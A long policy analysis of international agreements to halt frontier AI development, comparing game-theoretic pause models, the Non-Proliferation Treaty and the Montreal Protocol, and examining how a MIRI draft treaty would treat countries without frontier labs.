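The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does if:

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The uncertainty σ determines how far a lead decides the contest, and a small σ means that the country in front almost always wins. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give:

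| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Joint pause can hold if C is at least | Joint pause is the only stable outcome if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Suppose both countries think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 2. If they are level, either a joint pause or a race can hold, depending on whether they trust each other. At 73%, both race because the laggard would break a pause and the frontrunner knows it. At 88%, the frontrunner is confident enough to pause alone, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. As the lead grows, the frontrunner becomes more willing to pause, while the laggard becomes less willing because a joint pause would probably end in its defeat.

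A smaller prize makes agreement easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can hold a joint pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect. Publishing research and sharing the benefits, as Plan A proposes, would reduce W and might offset some of the instability between evenly matched countries. A smaller prize also helps in Gan's game. If strategic control is worth 2 instead of 4, undetected cheating and a joint pause are both worth 1.6, so neither country gains by cheating.

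The two models differ in what they leave out:

| Assumption | Gan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Compute grows during the pause | One choice, made once |
| Cheating | Possible, and inspections cost money | Left out |
| Benefit of a lead | Time to respond to a cheat | A better chance of winning |
| Effect of greater danger | Can make the threat to restart unbelievable | Always favours pausing |

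This explains why the two papers seem to disagree about close rivals. Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause between equals can hold at a lower C, since neither is resigned to losing. Gan finds that equals have less time to catch each other cheating. In a real agreement, a large gap between the two countries may discourage the laggard from signing, while a small one makes the agreement harder to police.

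Roussel and colleagues think that C is rising, or at least that people believe it is. They cite warnings from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government would give up a likely victory to avoid a disaster. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead suggests that C is low in Washington, or that W is very high.

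### Countries and firms outside the deal

Both games have two players, and Plan A gives other countries a minor role. In Alexander's summary, they join the system as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create. He calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

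Other countries could catch up during a five-year pause, so that view is too dismissive. The follower Gan describes does little research of its own and still catches up with a halted leader in 12 months. A group of middle-sized countries six months behind could do the same if it had the chips and was not bound by the agreement. Roussel and colleagues also expect that additional players would leave less room for a moratorium. The United States and China therefore need other countries to comply, and their joint control of the chip supply would let them insist on it.

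Some other countries could bargain over the terms, because the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. Alexander describes places other than the two powers that design or make AI chips as client states "kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are part of the central problem. Taiwan would have to let China help decide who may buy its main export, and it could reasonably ask for security guarantees first.

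Countries without such a bottleneck would have much less influence. In the scenario, a training method becomes illegal everywhere when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. If an Indian company had built its products on continual learning, the 2031 phone call between the American and Chinese leaders could have made those products illegal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either power would let other nations cast a deciding vote.

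The offer of data centres is worth something, but countries would get them by permission rather than through a market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries by how competitive they are as places to build AI facilities and finds that speed of construction matters most. India is fifth and would rise to second if it built a year faster. Under Plan A, however quickly it built, India would still need the United States and China to supply the chips.

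Firms in these countries would do better than their governments. A developer such as Mistral could use the published research to reach the ceiling, and five years is ample time even for a company that starts far behind. Under a common halt, it would have to stop where it was. Under the plan, it would still need room in a licensed data centre, and the ban on advanced open-weight models would hurt it as much as it would hurt Moonshot.

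Their customers would have to accept foreign inspection. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would guarantee full privacy, with no record of what users ask, on computing equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while uses without that guarantee could have the equivalent of up to 100 billion chips. A Brazilian bank or a German ministry that relied on AI might then send its business through data centres whose traffic the American and Chinese governments could read. The author who replied to the critique thought the plan could work with a much larger private share.

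The critique compares Plan A unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to let weaker members settle disputes by rules rather than power. A similar procedure could let any country challenge a ban or a refusal to supply chips before a panel that neither the United States nor China controlled. Those two can protect themselves without such a procedure because each can threaten the other's data centres, so the demand for it would probably have to come from other countries.

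## How the nuclear and ozone treaties treated those behind

Leading powers have previously asked other countries to forgo a technology. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) let five states keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1990 its rich members agreed to pay poorer members to give up those chemicals. Researchers who study AI agreements often look to such treaties. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined past security agreements partly to learn how to balance power between nations and give states a reason to join.

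### Five nuclear powers and a cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after the cutoff, so no country could qualify by rushing to a test, and nothing a country did later could change its status. France and China stayed outside until 1992 and still joined as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested a device in 1974 and could have joined only by forgoing nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991.

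The effect of a similar rule for AI would depend heavily on its cut-off date. If only developers with a model as good as GPT-4 could stay at the frontier, a cut-off in March 2023 would have admitted one company, and a cut-off a year later would have admitted three.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an extreme case of grandfathering, and it also imposes unequal duties. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. The other members promised not to make or acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states.

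In return, Article IV gives every member the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amounts or deadlines. Countries that could pay, such as South Korea, bought reactors and built large nuclear industries. In Africa, only South Africa has a working nuclear power station. Article V also promised cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful uses such as excavation, but no country received one.

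Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, around 70,000 in the mid-1980s and about 12,000 in recent years. Most of the decline came after the Cold War ended and was probably due more to that than to Article VI. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty has disarmed, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

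The non-nuclear states had one good opportunity to demand more. Article X of the NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to disarmament principles that included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Countries signed it that year, but it has never entered into force. The non-nuclear majority can no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse, and it cannot amend the NPT without the votes of all five nuclear powers.

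### Security for those left behind, and India's refusal

Defenders of the treaty argue that non-nuclear states gained security because their neighbours gave up the bomb as well. Suppose two rival neighbours can each build one. A bomb is worth 3 to its owner, costs 2 to build and does 4 of harm to the neighbour by threatening it. The table gives the result for one of the countries:

| | Neighbour builds | Neighbour does not build |
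|---|---|---|
| Country builds | −3 | +1 |
| Country does not build | −4 | 0 |

Each country does better by building nuclear weapons, whatever the other does, so without a treaty both build them and end up with a payoff of −3. If both join the treaty and comply, each gets 0. They remain permanently behind the five nuclear powers but are better off than they would have been in a regional arms race. A treaty can therefore entrench the leaders and still benefit the countries it holds back.

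The record gives this defence some support. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped limit the spread.

The same numbers help explain why India refused to join. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, was one of the five countries the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. India would have been at −4 inside the treaty but could reach −3 by building its own bomb. India also objected on principle that the treaty was discriminatory, because most countries had to renounce nuclear weapons immediately while the five had no deadline for giving up theirs. It also wanted to remain free to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, and it described its 1974 test as one.

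India was one of 21 countries that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, according to the IAEA's record of the vote. Brazil, Argentina and France also abstained, and four countries voted against. Brazil and Argentina joined the treaty in the 1990s, after ending their own nuclear rivalry, while Pakistan stayed out because India did.

Staying out of the nuclear treaty carried a smaller penalty than one might expect. Members had to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors, but the treaty let suppliers sell to outsiders as long as inspectors covered the items sold. India, which had stayed out, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. The main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed in 1992 to sell to non-nuclear states only if they had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities.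 In 2008 the group exempted India, which gained access to much of the peaceful nuclear trade that Article IV promises to members while keeping its weapons.

### A delay for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used to fight fires. Rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. According to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), they had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of the CFCs, at least 22 times as much per head as the rest of the world. The original schedule required them to freeze their CFC use at 1986 levels in July 1989 and halve it within ten years.

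The original version of the ozone treaty's *Article 5*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country delay compliance by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per head a year and stayed below that level during the delay. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used up to about 330,000 tonnes a year. The rule worked rather like a capability ceiling for countries behind in AI, because developing countries could increase their use up to the limit while the leading users cut theirs.

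China and India still refused to join. The limit was well below what rich countries were used to, and the treaty promised help with new technology without naming an amount. A country could also miss the threshold. At a 1990 meeting, a delegate from a developing country outside the treaty complained that the country's consumption per head left it awkwardly between the two groups.

The rich countries could not ignore these refusals. China and India could bargain because they could have undone the treaty's work by staying outside it. By 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four, and demand for refrigerators was growing quickly in both. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil alone would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four obeyed the treaty's limits.

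### The fund that China and India demanded

In 1989, China proposed an international fund financed entirely by industrial countries. India was more worried about technology, fearing that its factories would come to depend on replacement chemicals that only Western companies could make. Critics called this dependence "green imperialism". India wanted the means to produce the chemicals itself.

The members settled the terms in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's official record, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), describes the bargaining. The programme's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that two newly industrialising countries with over a third of the world's people needed incentives to skip CFCs. Britain offered the fund at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. At the end, India's delegate said the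 original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but the new text met many of their concerns. The Indian and Chinese delegations would both recommend that their governments join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich members pay into it roughly according to their share of the UN budget, on top of their other aid. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to a safer chemical. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the rich countries. Each group received seven seats on the committee that runs the fund.

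The amended treaty also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that did not get enough help could notify the others, who then could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do. India's environment minister told parliament in August 1990 that India's position on this link had been "largely accepted", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1990). The NPT's non-nuclear members have no comparable right to withhold compliance if the five nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm.

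Pfluger finds that China and India joined the ozone treaty for somewhat different reasons. China wanted its exporters to keep up with new technology, and its environment agency stood to gain staff and influence from running the projects. India expected more trouble at home, because two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government could hardly find. It joined mainly to receive the payments and avoid trade sanctions.

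### What the fund paid for

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, members had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025. The fund had approved $4.49 billion of that for spending and paid out $3.90 billion. It has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries and phased out 510,094 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, for less than $9,000 in approved spending per tonne. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

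Countries receive funding for specific costs, not simply a lump sum. Multilateral Fund (2025) sets out the current rules for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs. A maker of household refrigerators can usually receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so a factory that uses 100 tonnes a year could claim almost $1.4 million. Small makers of commercial refrigerators get 32% more per kilogram than large ones. When a chemical plant closes, the fund can cover its lost profit and compensate its workers. It can also pay for patents and royalties.

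These rules also have a cut-off date, but unlike the NPT's, it is meant to stop companies from building plants just to be paid to convert them. Factories built after 1 January 2020, or 2024 in some countries, do not qualify for the money. However, members chose the dates in 2016, so companies still had several years to build.

Technology proved harder to get than money. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes a $2.8 million Indian project to develop a process for making HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs. The fund turned it down because it would have created a new plant instead of replacing an existing one. Critics concluded that the fund would help India only to buy from multinationals. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, a review of the treaty's first decade, also says that the owners of the new technologies did not want to lose their monopolies or trade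 secrets. Money was sometimes late too, and India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* lists France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that fell behind on early contributions.

The rich countries' promise to pay depends on a new negotiation every three years. The fund's budget grew from $160 million for 1991 to 1993 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. But in November 2026 the members agreed on only $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier periods. Their expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports, so the package covers 41% to 57% of it. The rich countries paid most reliably to phase out CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer above their own citizens, and they may have less interest in the remaining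 work.

### Quotas, windfalls and a tax

The ozone treaty could also enrich the companies it restricted. Hembra (1989), in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, explained why to the U.S. Senate on behalf of Congress's audit office. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given each American producer a quota based on its 1986 output. Supply would fall, prices would rise, and the existing producers would profit from the increase. The EPA expected "substantial windfalls" for a small number of firms and worried that these firms might delay safer chemicals to prolong their profits.

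In a simplified example, producers sell 100 million kilograms of a chemical at $1 a kilogram, which just covers their costs. Each 50-cent price rise cuts demand by 20 million kilograms.

| Policy | Price per kilogram | Kilograms sold | Producers' windfall | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.00 | 100 million | None | None |
| Quota of 80 million | $1.50 | 80 million | $40 million | None |
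| Same quota, tax of $0.40 | $1.50 | 80 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| Same quota, tax of $0.70 | $1.70 | 72 million | None | $50.4 million |

The smaller tax takes most of the windfall and does not affect customers, because the quota had already raised the price to $1.50. The larger tax takes all of the windfall and reduces sales below the quota.

The EPA considered charging fees or auctioning the quotas but was unsure whether it had the legal authority. Congress settled the matter by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990. The tax also applied to imports and was refunded to exporters, so foreign producers gained no advantage. New Rules, an American policy project, puts the revenue at $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994. Hoerner found that the tax reduced production well beyond what the treaty required, as shown in the last row of the table.

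The revenue from 1994 alone was about twice the Multilateral Fund's three-year budget for 1994 to 1996. Congress kept it for general spending, but could have used the incumbents' windfall to pay the followers' costs and had money left over. An AI halt that let leading labs charge more for existing models would create a similar windfall, which governments could tax in the same way.

### The two bargains compared

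| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Date that fixed special rights | Nuclear test before 1967 | Producers' output in 1986, for American quotas |
| Final position of followers | Permanently without the weapon | Same phase-out as the leaders, but later |
| Transfers | A promise to exchange technology | A fund that pays the agreed extra costs |
| Control | Each of the five can block amendments | Rich and poor countries must both approve spending |
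| Enforcement | Inspections in non-nuclear states | Reporting, and limits on trade with non-members |
| Expiry | Reviewed after 25 years, then indefinite | No end date, but the ten-year delay ran out |
| Notice to leave | Three months | One year, after four years of obligations |

The most important difference, shown in the second row, is that rich countries had to give up CFCs themselves, and did so before developing countries. The five nuclear powers asked other countries to go without nuclear weapons but have never given up their own.

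Trade penalties made it costly to stay outside the ozone treaty. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and the ban was to extend to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. This gave a country that planned to export refrigerators a strong reason to join. The 1987 text, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), let members keep importing from a non-member that had complied in full, so a country could avoid the penalty without signing.

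Payments, penalties and substitutes supported one another. A developing country could believe it would get new refrigerators because companies were investing heavily in the replacement chemicals. Du Pont alone spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988, according to Hembra, and planned to produce three commercially. The leading producers also had less to fear from the treaty if they could sell the replacements.

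Governments limited ozone-depleting chemicals before every substitute was ready. By 1989, makers of disposable food packaging had switched to a less harmful chemical, but nothing matched halons for fighting fires, and safety tests on other substitutes would take years. The limits gave companies a reason to find the missing substitutes.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the NPT and its inspectors as one of the clearest historical models for governing advanced AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know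 which policies would not work.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached that point with AI, so China might see a treaty that locked in the American lead as more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT.

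Inspection is another difficulty. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good template for setting limits on AI but a poor one for enforcing them, since "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". He overstates the difference. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could track much as they track uranium, as they would under Plan A. But the similarity applies only to training a model. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

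A few failures would also matter more under an AI treaty than under the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down but notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. Its draft treaty treats even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, an AI treaty with the NPT's record of four failures in over half a century would be disastrous.

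AI development also moves much faster than nuclear weapons development. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, almost four years after it announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty, one month more than the NPT requires, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken four months. This would give the treaty's members just enough time to respond to an outsider that was building one, but only if inspectors spotted the construction almost as soon as it began.

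Finke also looked at how eight arms-control and environmental arrangements end, including both treaties discussed here. None sets out how members would agree that it had done its job. Finke suggests a fixed term for an AI treaty, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The fixed term would give a trailing country some of the bargaining power that the non-nuclear states lost in 1995.

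Article IV is the hardest part of the NPT to copy. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so inspectors can often tell a peaceful programme from a military one. But a model good enough to design new medicines may also be good enough to help design a virus. A promise to share peaceful AI with countries that give up dangerous AI would be difficult to keep without also sharing some dangerous capabilities.

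### Where the ozone comparison fails for AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, identifiable alternatives and payments that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It suggests similar payments for AI but warns that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisation and affects competition more immediately. Pfluger doubts that the ozone terms would work even for other environmental problems, unless negotiators could find suitable payments and back them with the threat of sanctions.

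A ten-year delay made sense for CFCs because the damage built up over decades and poor countries used little. The same delay would not work for AI, because Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and a follower given even a year's delay could reach the frontier and pass it. A delay would be safe only if it ended when the follower reached a capability ceiling, much as Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol capped consumption at 0.3 kilograms per person.

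The lack of a substitute is probably a bigger obstacle. Countries could give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration because other coolants worked. No one has a safe replacement for superintelligence that offers the same scientific, economic and military benefits. Today's models could do much of the ordinary work, but a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals would not accept them as equivalent. Substitutes can also cause new problems. HFCs spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut those too.

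Trade penalties might transfer better to AI, because most countries depend on imported AI chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, would share AI's benefits with participants and deny essential inputs to outsiders. The United States has already largely used this penalty against China, since its chip controls are in force without any treaty. The remaining incentive would be an offer to lift the controls if China complied, as the ozone treaty allowed for non-members, but Amodei wants to keep them even while seeking China's cooperation.

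Compensation for an AI pause would also cost far more. The $5.14 billion that members pledged to the ozone fund over 35 years is about 8% of what Anthropic raised from investors in May 2026. Paying frontier labs for lost growth is therefore unrealistic. Funding trailing countries' access to existing models would be much cheaper, though nobody could calculate their "incremental costs" as precisely as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

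The fund pays to convert or close existing plants, so India's plan for a new one did not qualify. If an AI pause used the same rule, a country with an AI industry could ask for compensation for what it had to stop, but a country that had never been able to build a frontier model would have nothing to claim.

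## A worldwide halt and what it could offer countries without frontier labs

A worldwide halt would bind even countries that have never built a frontier model. In November 2025, Barnett, Scher and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, set out such a halt as a draft treaty of 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that neither the United States nor China was yet worried enough to sign, and described many of their numbers as guesses.

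The authors want every country to join because a smaller halt would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too, the halt would probably last a couple of years, until the next-closest developer caught up.

### What the treaty would limit

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer may use only methods on an approved list, must show the treaty's technical staff its code and data, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP doesn't require permission.

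The limit of 10²⁴ is below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, used about four times as much training compute. Since the draft lets existing models keep running, leading developers could keep selling models that newcomers would not be allowed to match.

Countries without frontier labs could still train models up to the limit, and the hardware would not cost much by a government's standards. By the draft's figures, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days and cost roughly $31 million in 2025. The draft also cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model trained at the limit in late 2026 would be about as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier.

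The treaty would then try to stop that trend by banning research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, including publishing or teaching such research. Within 120 days, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, inspected site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to other members, would need the consent of both the United States and China.

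| Rule | Who loses something they can do now | Who loses only a future option |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Frontier developers and others that train at this scale | Countries that have never trained at this scale |
| American and Chinese permission from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Universities, start-ups and public labs that train mid-sized models | Countries with no such projects yet |
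| Large clusters only in inspected sites | Owners of private clusters, above all in the United States | Countries that planned to build their own |
| Consent for sales of chipmaking equipment | Equipment makers and the chip factories they supply | Countries that hoped to start a chip industry |
| No research into better methods or chips | AI and chip researchers, especially at the leading firms | Countries that hoped to catch up with few chips |

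Frontier developers lose most, but the second rule also affects much smaller developers. A Brazilian university that wants to train a Portuguese model with 10²³ FLOP needs no foreign permission today. Under the draft, an inspector from either Washington or Beijing could refuse permission. The research ban also blocks the cheapest way to catch up, since countries with few chips have the most to gain from methods that need fewer.

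The paper lists the loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's costs. That is right relative to where American labs were heading. Compared with today, though, the United States would keep its lead over most countries for as long as the existing American models stayed in service.

Existing models might not stay in service on the same terms. The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By May 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's new code. The draft accepts that once a model can automate much of AI development, a treaty must also restrict how people use it. The leaders would therefore probably give up more under a 2026 version than under the 2025 text.

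### Who would govern and inspect

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that adjusts the thresholds and coordinates inspections. The Council could admit other members, and the treaty's drafters expect states with great power or leverage over AI development to negotiate for a place.

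The remaining members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. Each would also appoint a representative to the division that defines forbidden research. They would pay nothing towards the regular budget, because Council members would fund it.

Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, while a third country could not. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, which would also run their own checks. Other members would have no right to the full record.

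The agreement has no end date. The proposal gives possible reasons to lift the limits, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but the articles leave the decision to the Council. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades to become confident enough to resume development. A trailing country would therefore accept its position for an unknown period and give the two leaders the power to end the halt.

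A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, members could sabotage or even bomb the project as a last resort. These terms formally apply equally to the United States and China, but only a very powerful country could hope to defy them.

### What a joining country would get

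The main reward for joining the treaty would be permission to keep using AI. Member countries could own large clusters under supervision, buy new chips and run existing models. The treaty would deny AI chips to non-members. It would also encourage research on specific uses such as drug discovery and allow exceptions to the training limits in areas such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

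Beyond that, the draft treaty offers almost nothing. It has no fund, no share of AI revenue, no discount on models and no payment for compliance costs. Under Article XIII, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The accompanying discussion suggests that security and access to AI infrastructure could attract countries, but no article promises either. The preamble imitates the nuclear treaty's language about sharing benefits, but the draft has no equivalent of that treaty's Article IV.

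The nearest thing to a transfer comes in the second stage of a hypothetical six-stage path towards the treaty, when countries would pool resources so that each could benefit from AI without a full programme of its own. The United States and China would make joint declarations in the first stage and notify each other of large training runs in the second. Inspections would be tested in the third stage, and the halt would start in the fourth. The last two stages would cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. The proposal includes no amounts for the pooled resources and no explanation of who would own the superintelligence.

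Supporters of a treaty to halt AI development worldwide would probably reply that survival is benefit enough. If superintelligence has even a 10% chance of killing everyone, every country gains a great deal from preventing its development. However, a country would enjoy that safety without joining, provided that the others stopped. The treaty therefore relies on withholding chips from countries that refuse to join. This threat works best against countries that already use many chips, and a country that uses almost none has little to lose by staying out.

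### Unequal capacity to comply

Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, warns of a different problem in UNU's *The Algorithm Divide* (2026). Strict AI rules require legal, technical and institutional resources that many developing countries lack. Safety rules could then act as "non-tariff barriers", which keep goods out of a market without taxing them. A firm might have a safe product but be unable to afford to prove that it is safe. Marwala sees the capacity to regulate as a comparative advantage in its own right, spread as unevenly as data and computing power.

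In *The AI Race*, a personal paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Uribe Terán (2025) says that American and European rules are moving apart, and that countries with less infrastructure and expertise have more trouble coping with several systems at once. A single worldwide treaty would ease that problem if it replaced the separate systems, but not if it were added to them.

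Both papers are about AI regulation in general, not a pause. Their argument fits a licensing system better than a ban, because a firm that only uses existing models would not have to prove compliance with a ban on large training runs. It fits the draft's middle band well, where a developer must submit its code and data and wait for two foreign inspectors. It also fits the duties of governments, since every member would need an agency that keeps track of AI researchers and protected channels for whistleblowers. Any member with large clusters would also need a register of chips, updated at least every 90 days. Much of this administration would be the same for a country with three clusters as for one with 3,000.

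Some proposals would use trade barriers deliberately. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme that would certify countries for meeting safety standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would put equal pressure on governments that refused the rules and those that accepted them but could not afford to carry them out, so help with compliance would have to come before the penalties.

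So far, governments have talked more about AI rules and access than about a halt. At the Paris summit in February 2025, as Uribe Terán recounts, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common standards and for wider access where computing power, talent, data or money is scarce. A treaty like the draft would set common standards but do nothing to widen access. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, told the same summit that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", most of which are based in the United States. He concluded that governments should regulate less, which would leave the existing gap in place. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China calls for equal rights to develop AI, a principle that is hard to reconcile with a council of two.

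### Terms that could be added

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines ways to spread the gains from AI. It covers benefit sharing in general, including its possible use in safety agreements. Most of the options could be included in a halt agreement, but they differ greatly in how much dangerous capability they would spread.

Access to permitted models is the easiest to provide. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, or governments could subsidise the price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Over a year, that was at least a fifth of average income in countries where income per head was $1,145 or less. For a subscription to take the same share of income at $1,145 a head as it did at $80,000, it would have to cost about 29 cents a month. OpenAI would almost certainly lose money on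 an active subscriber at that price, and customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get it.

This kind of access would do little to weaken a halt, because the company would keep the weights, could watch for misuse and could cut off a user. But the value of such access depends on basic infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online.

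Shared compute would let countries build their own applications. Dennis and colleagues suggest a common pool of chips, modelled on CERN, or subsidies for renting chips in the cloud. A leading lab normally wants every chip for itself, but a halt would free the chips used for capability research. If American owners gave up 5% of their computing power, the pool would hold 3.6% of the world's total on Bogaart and colleagues' figures, more than a third of what China has. The owners would lose whatever they could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

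Renting out computing power is fairly safe under a halt if inspectors can tell running a model from training one. Handing over chips is riskier, because 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's training limit in little more than a day. Dennis and colleagues also cite research suggesting that sharing technology can encourage a trailing country to race by bringing the lead within reach. An enforced halt would suppress that temptation, but the temptation would return if the halt collapsed.

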